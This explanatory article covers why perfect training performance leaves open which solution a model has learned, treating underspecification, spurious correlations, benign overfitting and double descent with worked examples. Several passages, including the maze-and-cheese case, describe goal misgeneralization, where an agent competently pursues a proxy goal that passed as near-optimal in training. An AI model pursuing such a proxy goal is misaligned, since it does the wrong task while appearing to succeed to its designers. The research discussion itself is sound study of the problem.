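# Why perfect training performance says little about which solution a model has learned

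## What does a perfect training score establish, and what does it leave open?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers collect example inputs paired with the right outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match. Large networks can often match every example, which is called a perfect fit, or interpolation. But a large network can usually reach a perfect fit in an enormous number of ways, and the resulting models can behave differently on inputs unlike the examples. Statisticians study which of these solutions training finds in order to explain why perfect fits often predict new data well. AI safety researchers worry that a model with a perfect training score may have learned something other than what its designers wanted.

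### Why there are so many perfect fits

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences the next. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the right answer as a single number, and training lowers the average loss over the examples in many small steps. At each step, the computer calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss and moves the parameter slightly that way. The error that remains on these examples is the training error, which is zero in a perfect fit. Engineers measure the test error by scoring the finished model on examples they held back from training.

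Each training example requires the model's output at one input to equal a given label, which is one equation in the parameters. A system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. For example, one linear equation in two unknowns has a line of solutions. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves the corresponding result for networks. With n parameters, d examples and a single output number, where n is larger than d, the perfect fits generically form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, if there are any. ("Generically" allows for an arbitrarily small change to the labels, and the proof assumes that the outputs vary smoothly with the parameters.) For a million parameters and ten thousand examples, that surface has 990,000 dimensions.

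Cooper also showed that a perfect fit exists for any labels, even random ones, when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. So zero training error by itself establishes only that the network gives the right outputs on those examples, which a lookup table could also do.

### Two gaps

To be more than a lookup table, a model has to generalize in two ways. First, it has to work on new examples from the same source as the training examples, called the training distribution. A held-out test set measures this. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that engineers usually split one dataset at random, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution. If a finished model gets 1,000 fresh examples right, that is evidence that its true error rate is below 0.3%, because a model with an error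 rate of 0.3% or higher would get them all right less than 5% of the time. This holds however many parameters the model has.

A perfect training score is evidence about the distribution the training data came from. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) starts from the point that a guarantee from learning theory relates performance on a sample to expected performance only under the same loss and the same distribution.

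The second gap is between performance on the training distribution and performance on inputs from outside it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured this gap with pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations. It misidentified 19% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so reliance on the background is probably only part of the explanation.

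More pictures from the original ten cameras would not add any from the other nine. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give a cleaner demonstration. They trained a small language model on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training distribution. The model's loss is therefore the same whatever it writes after such a prompt, even with infinite data. When given prompts of this kind, the model still matched the numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other models, trained with an extra set of helpful or poisoned examples, reached the same test loss but matched the numbers at very different rates.

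Outside toy languages, few inputs have a probability of exactly zero, and a large enough sample would eventually include the rare ones. They would still have almost no effect on the average score. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a self-driving system that learns to imitate human drivers. It can improve its average score by predicting routine trajectories a little better while responding worse to rare hazards.

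### Cows and grass

The usual everyday case is a cow detector. Its designers want it to detect cows, and that is the intended objective: what the designers wanted the model to learn to do. But most photographed cows stand on grass, so a program that detects grass could earn the same score on a typical collection of pictures. Detecting grass is then a proxy objective, one that earns the same score in training and comes apart from the intended objective elsewhere. (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use "proxy" differently, for the training criterion itself. In the cow case every label may be correct.)

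Telling the two objectives apart requires distinguishing inputs, on which solutions that agree in training give different outputs, such as a picture of a cow on a beach or a meadow with no cow in it. Beery and colleagues ran a commercial image-labelling service on three photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, its top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside photograph, its top five labels included water and beach but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal". Geirhos and colleagues report the opposite mistake, in which a network can label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

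The three photographs are only an anecdote from 2018, but newer models have the same problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a test of 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 124 kinds of misleading correlation. The best model answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. The test's makers built it from another model's mistakes, so that figure does not measure accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still treats links between objects and backgrounds as a fault to fix.

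### A model with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand can show the problem. It takes a pair of numbers, (x1, x2), and outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2. Every training input has the form (s, 2s), with the label s. The designers want the model to output x1, but x2 is always twice x1 in training, so outputting half of x2 matches the labels equally well.

On a training input the model outputs w1·s + 2·w2·s. For any s other than zero, this equals s exactly when

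w1 + 2·w2 = 1.

Every example from this training distribution yields this same equation, so examples after the first rule out no additional weights.

The weights (1, 0), which use only the intended feature, and the weights (0, 0.5), which use only the proxy, both satisfy the equation. Both models have zero error on the training set and on any test set from the same source. But on the input (1, 0), whose right answer is 1, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

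These are two of infinitely many perfect fits, one for each value of w2, with w1 = 1 − 2·w2. On a general input (a, b), such a fit outputs a + w2·(b − 2a). The right answer is a, so the error is w2·(b − 2a). This is zero on every input in the training distribution, where b = 2a, but elsewhere it is zero only if w2 is zero. For example, the weights (−9, 5) fit perfectly but output −9 on the input (1, 0), where the right answer is 1. Since all these solutions fit the training data equally well, the optimizer determines which one the model learns.

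One labelled example at (1, 0) would force w1 to equal 1 and w2 to equal 0. A real network would need many more such examples, and somebody would have to know which kind to collect. The examples also have to be common enough to appear in the training set. If one input in 10,000 from the training source were (1, 0), about nine in ten training sets of 1,000 examples would not include it, and the proxy weights would have a mean squared error of only 0.0001 on the full distribution.

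In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind for agents that learn from rewards. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A maze distinguishes the two goals if some best way of pursuing the corner is not a best way of getting the cheese. In practice, training only comes within some small tolerance of the best possible average reward. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the share of distinguishing mazes is no larger than that tolerance, a policy that pursues the corner in every maze can pass as near-optimal. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but how likely it is depends on which policies training tends to find.

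### Underspecification

The standard name for this situation is underspecification, from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In it, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a machine-learning pipeline (the data, the type of model and the training procedure together) underspecified if it could produce many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. A good test score on that distribution therefore doesn't rule out underspecification. Underspecification becomes a problem when these predictors behave differently on inputs from other distributions.

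D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a second kind of failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use the wrong feature. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they suspect. The marks may reflect information the doctor had that isn't visible in the photograph, so a model that ignored them would score worse. In an underspecified problem, a model with the intended behaviour scores as well as any other, but nothing in the pipeline favours it.

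The simplest example in D'Amour et al. is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. With β = 0.2 per day and D = 10 days, the growth rate is 0.1 per day, and with β = 0.6 and D = 2 it is the same. The two curves start out the same, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 1.5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues found forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

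Researchers have repeatedly found that deep networks differing only in arbitrary training choices can score almost the same on data from the training distribution but very differently on other data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one speech-recognition model six times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events in training such as the order of the examples. On held-out speech from the training collection, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first collection did worst on the second. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude that, without further assumptions, scores on the training distribution are not a reliable way to pick the model that will do best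 on other distributions.

### Four ways in which two perfect fits can differ

Two networks that fit the training data perfectly can have different parameters but behave identically. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a hidden layer together with all their connections, the list of parameters changes but the output stays the same on every possible input. In many networks, the engineer can also triple the weights going into a neuron and divide the outgoing weights by three without changing the output. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey such operations in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* and attribute much of the surplus of perfect fits to them, so the 990,000 dimensions overstate how much behaviour can vary. Reizinger and colleagues point out that these equivalent networks can start to behave differently if they are trained further, because the same training step acts differently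 on different parameters.

Only a difference in the function computed directly affects behaviour. Two models that compute different functions give different outputs on at least one input, as the two sets of weights above do on (1, 0). This matters in practice only if the models receive such inputs.

Networks can also differ in mechanism, the internal computation that produces a model's outputs. For example, one program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another gets the same total by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and one from ordinary training. The picture shows each network's output for every possible input, so the two networks compute the same function,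 even though their internal parts looked radically different. A difference in mechanism therefore need not change behaviour, but it may still be the best available clue to behaviour on untested inputs. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that models generalize differently because of differences in their internal algorithms and representations.

The last difference, in objective, is the hardest to pin down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a deliberately minimal definition, under which a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the model as performing that task well there. The model need not represent the goal internally or want anything. Under this definition, a difference in objective is a special kind of difference in function, where a model stays competent on new inputs but performs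 the wrong task. Agents have done this in experiments. Behaviour can also be consistent with several goals at once. For example, if a mouse has only ever found cheese in the corner, its behaviour fits the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner equally well until someone moves the cheese.

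## How can a model fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well?

Large neural networks often predict new examples from the training distribution well even when they have matched every training label, including the mistakes that real labels contain. One would expect matching the mistakes to lead to bad predictions, and statistics textbooks often present a perfect fit as something to avoid. Statisticians have worked out how a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well in simple cases, and the same work shows how easily good prediction can fail.

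### Networks that memorize random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues measured how much a standard network can memorize. They trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. With the correct labels, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. When they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network with the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing.

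Training took longer on the random labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, another network matched 95.2% of the random labels, even though the researchers had not tuned its settings for them. When they randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still matched every training label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So one network can learn the pattern in the correct labels while it memorizes the random ones.

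Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error using the size of the model class, the set of functions the model could compute with some setting of its parameters. A standard measure of size, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best function in the class can match random labels on the given inputs. If even the best function can hardly match them, every function in the class must do about as well on new data as in training. These networks can match random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound is trivial.

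A better measure of the class wouldn't help, because both runs used the same class and the same number of examples. Any upper bound on the gap that depends only on those two things must hold for both runs. The gap was about 90 percentage points with random labels, so the bound must be at least that large for the correct labels too, where the gap was 14.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we can't account for generalization just by saying that training only reaches a small, simple part of the function class. If the reachable functions were that simple, the network could not have matched the random labels. Whether simplicity explains generalization in some subtler way is a separate question. Explicit regularization, meaning anything engineers add to training to discourage overfitting, doesn't explain it either. Zhang and colleagues got 89.05% test accuracy with two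 such aids, only about three points more than without them.

### Where the noise goes

Linear regression, which fits models like the earlier one with two weights, is simple enough to show what happens to the noise. When there are more features than examples, many solutions again fit the data perfectly. Most of the theory studies the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to this solution, and a later section explains why.

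Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) illustrate the result in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* by fitting noisy samples of a smooth S-shaped curve, using more polynomial degrees than samples. High-degree polynomials need larger weights to have the same effect, so the minimum-norm solution fits as much as it can with low degrees and uses high degrees only for the rest. The fitted function combines a smooth curve that is useful for prediction with narrow spikes that fit the noise at the training points.

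For example, suppose the true label depends only on one strong feature, which has variance 1. Each input also has 10,000 weak features that are unrelated to the label, each with variance 0.0001. There are 100 training examples, and every label includes random noise with variance 1.

Whatever weight the model gives the strong feature, each training example has some error left over, which is mostly noise. The weak features have to cancel that error exactly. This is easy because random vectors in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so a set of weights that points along one example's weak features changes the prediction for that example and barely changes the predictions for the other 99. The minimum-norm solution adds up 100 of these corrections, one per example.

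The weak features of a new input are nearly perpendicular to all 100 corrections, so the corrections barely change its prediction even though the model has memorized all the label noise. Together they change the prediction by a random amount with a variance of about 100/10,000 = 0.01, which is 1% of the label noise's variance.

The minimum-norm solution fits the signal almost entirely with the strong feature, because a single weight on that feature serves all 100 examples, while the weak features would need a separate correction for each one. Fitting the signal with the strong feature therefore takes a much smaller squared norm, and the solution shrinks that feature's weight by only about 1%. If the weak features had 100 times the variance, the corrections would need only a hundredth of the squared norm, and the model would lose about half of the signal.

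*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) states that, in problems of this kind, the total variance of the weak features has to be far below the number of examples, which in turn has to be far below the number of weak features. Here the total variance is 1, and there are 100 examples and 10,000 weak features.

### The condition for linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved a general version that needs no sharp line between strong and weak features. Let λ_1, λ_2 and so on be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, from largest to smallest. (They are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.) Leave out the first k directions and define two "effective ranks" for the rest:

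r_k = (sum of λ_i over i > k) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of λ_i over i > k)² / (sum of λ_i² over i > k)

Both ranks measure the effective number of directions that share the remaining variance. If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. If one direction has nearly all the remaining variance, both are close to 1.

Now let n be the number of examples, and let K be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b·n, where b is a constant larger than 1. The first K directions do the predicting, and the rest absorb the noise. Up to constant factors, the theorem says that label noise raises the test error by

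(noise variance) × (K/n + n/R_K).

The first term, K/n, is the usual error from estimating K weights from n noisy examples. The second, n/R_K, is the error that noise adds to new predictions through the weak directions, and it is small when there are many more such directions than examples. The theorem has matching lower bounds for these two terms, so a better analysis could not remove them. The minimum-norm solution also shrinks the signal, which adds error even without noise. This error is small if r_0/n is small, where r_0 is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. In the example with one strong feature, K is 1 and R_K is 10,000, so both noise terms are 0.01, and r_0/n is 0.02.

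Overfitting is benign if K/n, n/R_K and r_0/n all go to zero as the number of examples, n, grows. Meeting some of these conditions can mean failing another. For example, with equal variance in every direction and far more directions than examples, the noise spreads out harmlessly, but r_0 equals the number of directions, so r_0/n is large and the signal is lost too.

The spectrum λ_k = 1/k² fails because K/n never shrinks. The variance beyond direction k adds up to about 1/k, and the next direction has variance of about 1/k², so the ratio r_k is about k. It reaches b·n only when k is about b·n, so K is at least as large as the number of examples.

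The spectrum λ_k = 1/(k·ln²(k + 1)) passes. Its tail is heavier, and r_k is about k·ln k, so K is about b·n/ln n. Both noise terms then fall in proportion to 1/ln n. The overfitting is benign, but the noise terms shrink very slowly. Going from a million examples to a billion lowers them by only a third.

Among fixed spectra of this general form in infinitely many dimensions, only those that fall off as 1/k, with an extra logarithmic factor that keeps their sum finite, are benign. Bartlett and colleagues found that many more spectra are benign when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, n. Even a rapidly falling spectrum is then benign if the same small variance is added in every direction and the total added is far below n but not exponentially small.

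The theorem assumes that the best prediction is a linear function of the input, and that the input is built from independent components. Bartlett and colleagues say that it doesn't apply directly to deep networks. It doesn't even cover extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, because their features aren't independent in the required way.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

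Overfitting in deep networks does more harm than the term "benign" implies. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows without limit. In benign overfitting, test error approaches the lowest error any predictor could reach. In tempered overfitting, it settles at a higher level. In catastrophic overfitting, it grows without bound or, in classification, ends up no better than guessing.

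Copying the label of the most similar training example leads to tempered overfitting. If 10% of the labels in a two-category problem are wrong, the copied label is wrong about 10% of the time, however many examples there are. Fitting a polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every point leads to catastrophic overfitting, because the curve swings wildly between the points.

Mallinar and colleagues trained image networks to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. Among networks that fit every label, test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and larger training sets did not remove this damage. In another experiment, they trained a simpler network on handwritten digits, and it approached the best possible error when they stopped after one pass over the data. When they trained the same architecture to a perfect fit, its overfitting was tempered.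 They could only estimate from finite training sets where the error would settle as the data grew, but the results suggest that the label noise an ordinary network memorizes does limited but lasting harm.

This is consistent with the theorems, because most of them let the number of input dimensions grow faster than the number of examples, while a real task has a fixed number of dimensions however many examples are collected. Mallinar and colleagues also calculated how much fitting the noise raises test error in kernel regression, a relative of linear regression that can have infinitely many features. If the spectrum falls as 1/k^α, with α above 1, the test error ends up (α − 1) times the noise variance above the best possible. For 1/k², the excess equals the noise variance.

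Neither the training score nor the amount of noise a model has memorized distinguishes these regimes. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows that, in the limit of many examples, every perfect fit stores all of the label noise. If 10% of the labels in a two-category problem are flipped at random, the noise amounts to about 0.47 bits per example, or about 23,000 bits for 50,000 examples. Benign and tempered fits both store those bits and differ only in how much of the noise shows up in predictions on new inputs.

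### One fit, several problems

Whether overfitting is benign also depends on the loss used to judge predictions. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, observes that a model matching every label has zero training loss whether the loss is the squared error, the absolute error or something else. The minimum-norm solution is therefore the same for all of these losses, but the best predictions on new data may differ between them.

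Suppose the labels are random, 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, and there are enough weak features to absorb the noise. On new inputs, the minimum-norm solution predicts about 1, the average label. This is the best possible prediction for squared error, but its average absolute error is 1.8, compared with 1.0 for always predicting 0. Overfitting is therefore benign for squared error and can't also be benign for absolute error, because no single prediction minimizes both.

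Shamir gives an example with no label noise. The label is e^x, where x is the strong feature and is uniformly distributed between −a and a. The weak features vary more when x is larger. The best linear predictor slopes upwards, but the slope of the minimum-norm solution goes to zero. Examples with large labels have stronger weak features, so fitting their labels through those features adds little to the norm, and these examples affect the slope less. The spectrum looks ideal for benign overfitting, but the assumption that the true relation is linear fails.

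Classification tolerates larger errors in a model's output, because the output only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. Shamir proves that, under mild conditions, overfitting is benign if a linear boundary separates the correct labels by some margin and the share of flipped labels is small enough.

Whether overfitting is benign also depends on the norm being minimized. Different optimizers can favour perfect fits that are smallest by different measures, and Barzilai and Shamir studied a family of these called ℓp norms, where p = 2 is the usual length. They proved that overfitting can be benign for every p above 1, but under conditions that get harder to meet as p approaches 1. With 10,000 weak features, their proof requires the number of examples to be far below 10,000 for p = 2 and far below 40 for p = 1.25, though weaker conditions might be enough. For p = 1 and inputs made of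 random plus and minus signs, they found noise distributions for which the extra error grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. Earlier work had found benign overfitting for p = 1 with Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, so whether overfitting is benign at p = 1 depends on the exact shape of the input distribution.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, are the clearest practical case of harmful overfitting. In training, the computer adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to estimate that noise. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Overfitting is harmful here even though estimating noise is a regression problem, and a perfect fit can be harmless in other regression problems.

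*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) explains why overfitting is harmful in diffusion models. Training shows the model many noisy versions of each picture, typically around 2,000. The added noise averages out as usual, but this leaves the ideal denoiser for the training pictures alone, which pulls noisy inputs back towards those pictures. A model close to this denoiser does very well on training pictures with fresh noise but badly on new pictures, and it generates copies of its training data.

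They tested this with networks of about 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on between 512 and 8,192 small photographs of faces. They also solved a simplified model mathematically. In both cases, large models were still the best choice when properly regularized, by early stopping for the networks and by a penalty on large weights for the simplified model. So the harm came from letting large models reach a solution that was optimal for the wrong target, not from their size alone.

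### When good prediction needs a bad training score

A model can also predict well while fitting its training data badly. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) built a linear model in which a good predictor has to fit its training data badly. They call this benign misfitting.

Each input has one signal direction and d nuisance directions. The signal has variance γ, and each nuisance direction has variance 1. The correct label is the signal rescaled to variance 1, with no label noise. Every training example has the same signal and a label of 1, and the nuisance parts of different examples are perpendicular, which keeps the algebra exact. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1 on both training and new data.

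A linear model trained from zero is a weighted sum of its training inputs. With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and 100 training examples, when the model predicts on one of those inputs, the shared signal contributes in proportion to 100 × 100 = 10,000, and the example's own nuisance part contributes in proportion to 50,000. A perfect fit scales the total to 1, so only a sixth of the prediction comes from the signal. A new input's nuisance part is unrelated to those of the training examples, so the model predicts only about a sixth of the right value, and its test error is 0.70.

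Multiplying all the weights by about 5.7 nearly corrects this. The test error drops to 0.048, but the model now outputs 5.7 on every training example instead of the label, 1, so its training error is 22. Training error is the only number an engineer sees during training, so this model would look far worse than one that always outputs zero, even though it predicts much better.

The best model of this kind starts to predict usefully at around d/γ² = 5 examples, while the perfect fit needs around d/γ = 500. Both transitions are gradual. With 500 examples, the perfect fit has a test error of about 0.25, which the best model reaches with about 15. Ordinary training can also produce a model that predicts well with fewer examples than the perfect fit needs. With 100 examples, a single pass with large steps gives a test error of about 0.07 by the paper's formula, while the training error rises, but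 further passes over the same examples ruin the result.

The setting is artificial, and Ranade and Sahai show that a nonlinear method can avoid the trade-off. But they also prove that, if nothing is known in advance about the signal direction, linear models outside this family do no better on average. They report that the effect persists when training and test inputs come from the same random distribution.

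### Adversarial and shifted inputs

Everything so far concerns new data from the training distribution or one very close to it. On such data, the noise-absorbing part of the model is harmless because a random new input is nearly perpendicular to it, but an adversary can choose an input that isn't.

Ranade and Sahai calculate the effect in their model, here with the figures above and 100 examples. A change to the input that is a tenth as long as the input's nuisance part typically moves the better model's prediction by 0.02 if its direction is random. If an adversary points the change along the model's own nuisance weights, the prediction moves by about 4.8, although the right label stays the same and labels have a standard deviation of only 1. The perfect fit is less sensitive because its weights are smaller, but its prediction still moves by 0.8. Its sensitivity rises with more data until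 there are about 500 examples, then falls.

Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, studied a change in the distribution itself. They classified the minimum-norm solution in a similar model with one strong direction and many weak ones, and let the strength of the link between inputs and labels differ between training and test. In most of these cases, a perfect fit was no longer benign. It could stay benign when the strong direction had about as much variance as all the weak ones together, the labels depended only on that direction, and its link to them stayed the same. When that link changed, overfitting became catastrophic.

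Some of this isn't the fault of overfitting. If the rule that connects the strong direction to the labels changes after training, no method could have learned the new rule from the old labels. Nor does trouble require a shift. Even with the same distribution throughout, Li and Sonthalia found that making the strong direction stronger could turn tempered overfitting catastrophic before it became benign. (They measure error in absolute terms, and the labels in their model also vary more as that direction gets stronger, so part of the growth is a matter of scale.)

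Memorized noise can make predictions worse even when the relationship between the features and the label stays the same. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the noise that leaks into new predictions is proportional to the variance of the weak features in the new data. If that variance rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the leaked noise rises from 1% of the label noise to 100%, although the strong feature still predicts the label exactly as before and the weak features are still irrelevant to it. A test set from the training distribution would have shown leaked noise of only 1%.

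## How can the solution change while the training score stays perfect?

Once a model fits every training example, an engineer can still make it larger or train it for longer. The training score cannot improve further, but the solution and its predictions on new data can change a great deal.

### Larger models

As a model gets more parameters, its test error can peak near the interpolation threshold, the model size at which a perfect fit to the training data first becomes possible, and then fall again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) reported this pattern in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* and called it double descent. It extends the U-shaped curve found in textbooks, in which test error falls while the model picks up real patterns, then rises as it starts to fit noise. Earlier work had already found the peak. *A Brief Prehistory of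 Double Descent* (2020) traces it through research on linear classifiers, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) dates it to about three decades before it got its name.

Minimum-norm regression is simple enough to calculate the whole curve. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, took n examples and p independent features, each with a bell-curve distribution and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Once p is at least n + 2, the solution fits the training data perfectly, and its average squared error on new data, beyond the noise in the new labels themselves, is

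(noise variance) × n/(p − n − 1) + (squared length of the true weights) × (1 − n/p).

This assumes that the model includes every feature that matters. Any relevant feature it leaves out acts as extra noise.

The first term is the variance, the error that comes from fitting noise. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, this term is about 11.1 at 110 parameters, 1.01 at 200 and 0.11 at 1,000. The training error is zero at all three sizes.

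With 110 parameters, the model has only ten more unknowns than equations, so it has few ways to match the noisy labels, and all of them need large weights. With 1,000 parameters it has many more ways, and noise contributes about a hundredth as much to the squared length of the shortest solution. Below the threshold of 100 parameters, the variance term is p/(n − p − 1), which is 1.02 at 50 parameters and 10 at 90. The error therefore rises as the number of parameters approaches the threshold from either side, and its average is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 parameters.

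The second term, the bias, moves the other way. A hundred training inputs span only 100 of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution recovers only the part of the true weights that lies in those directions. On average it loses 9% of their squared length at 110 parameters, 50% at 200 and 90% at 1,000. If the true weights have a squared length of 10, the totals are:

| Parameters | Training error | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total |
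|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

The total error reaches its minimum of 5.4 at about 148 parameters, then rises towards 10, the error of a model that always outputs zero. Here the added features are irrelevant and vary as much as the useful ones, so the model loses most of the signal, as in the earlier case with equal variance in every direction.

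Larger models do better when the added features carry some signal. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also analyzed a case with 40 examples and 100 relevant features, where the features are added to the model in random order. Using all 100, well past the threshold, gives the lowest test error. But if the most useful features are added first, the best model has fewer than 40 features. A very large model is therefore a good choice mainly when nobody knows in advance which features matter.

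### Neural networks and more data

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same curve in ordinary neural networks. They trained image classifiers of many widths for 4,000 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set, with 15% of the labels randomized. Test error peaked at about the width where training error first got close to zero. Without label noise, the peak shrank to a plateau on CIFAR-10, but a peak remained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

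Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that at the threshold, effectively only one model fits the data, and forcing it to match a few wrong labels ruins its other predictions. Well past the threshold, many models fit the data, and training can find one that matches the wrong labels and still predicts well elsewhere. This is a theorem for linear models, but they offer it as an intuition for deep networks.

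"Deep Double Descent" also proposed a more general way to locate the peak in test error. The "effective model complexity" of a training procedure is the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly, and the peak is expected when this is close to the number of training examples. Widening the network or training it for longer raises the effective complexity. The proposal is loose, since the paper has no principled definition of "almost perfectly" (it uses a training error of 10%) and no way to predict how wide the peak will be.

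More data can therefore make a model worse by pushing it back towards the threshold. In the regression formula with 200 parameters, going from 100 to 190 examples raises the error due to noise from 1.01 to 21.1. The error falls back to 1 only at about 400 examples. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this in translation models, where models of some sizes did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000.

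### Is the second descent an artefact of counting parameters?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) objected that the horizontal axis of these plots mixes two things. They repeated three of the original demonstrations, which used decision trees, boosting (adding up many small trees, each correcting the last) and linear regression.

In the tree experiment, the parameter count first grows because a single tree gets more leaves. Once the tree can't grow any further, the count grows because the experimenter averages more trees, which statisticians already knew rarely does harm. The second descent starts exactly where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

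The switch is harder to see in linear regression. Up to n features, each new feature adds another weight to fit. Beyond n, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to compressing all the features into n combinations and fitting one weight to each. More features then improve the combinations without adding fitted weights.

Curth and colleagues then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Each prediction in these methods is a weighted sum of the training labels. To calculate the effective number, they square those weights, add them up, average the result over a set of inputs and multiply by n, the number of training examples. A method that copies the label of the nearest example scores n, and one that averages the ten nearest labels scores n/10.

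For a minimum-norm perfect fit, the effective number of parameters on the training inputs is always n, because each prediction is that example's own label. On new inputs, it can be far above or below n. In the calculation above, it is about 1,111 for a model with 110 parameters, 101 with 200 and 11 with 1,000, while on the training inputs it is 100 each time. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number on new inputs, all three double descent curves became U-shaped.

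The folding is partly built into the measure, because in the regression example the effective number is just 100 times the error from noise and so must rise and fall with it. Still, an engineer can compute the effective number without knowing the right answers on the new inputs, so it isn't simply the test error.

The objection also doesn't change the practical result. The model with 1,000 parameters still handles noise much better than the one with 110, with the same perfect training score. The objection changes the explanation to one that fits classical statistics without an exception, which is that the larger model makes simpler predictions on new inputs.

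Curth and colleagues limited their claim to methods other than deep learning. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the measure to neural networks by adding up a linear approximation of every training step. In networks with one hidden layer trained to tell cats from dogs, the effective number fell on new pictures as the networks grew past the threshold, but kept rising on training pictures. That supports the objection for small networks. The method needs the gradient for every training and test example at every step, and Jeffares and colleagues say this probably takes too much computation for extremely large networks.

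### Longer training

Double descent can also happen within a single training run. In large networks trained with label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues saw test error fall, rise as the networks started to fit the wrong labels, and then fall again.

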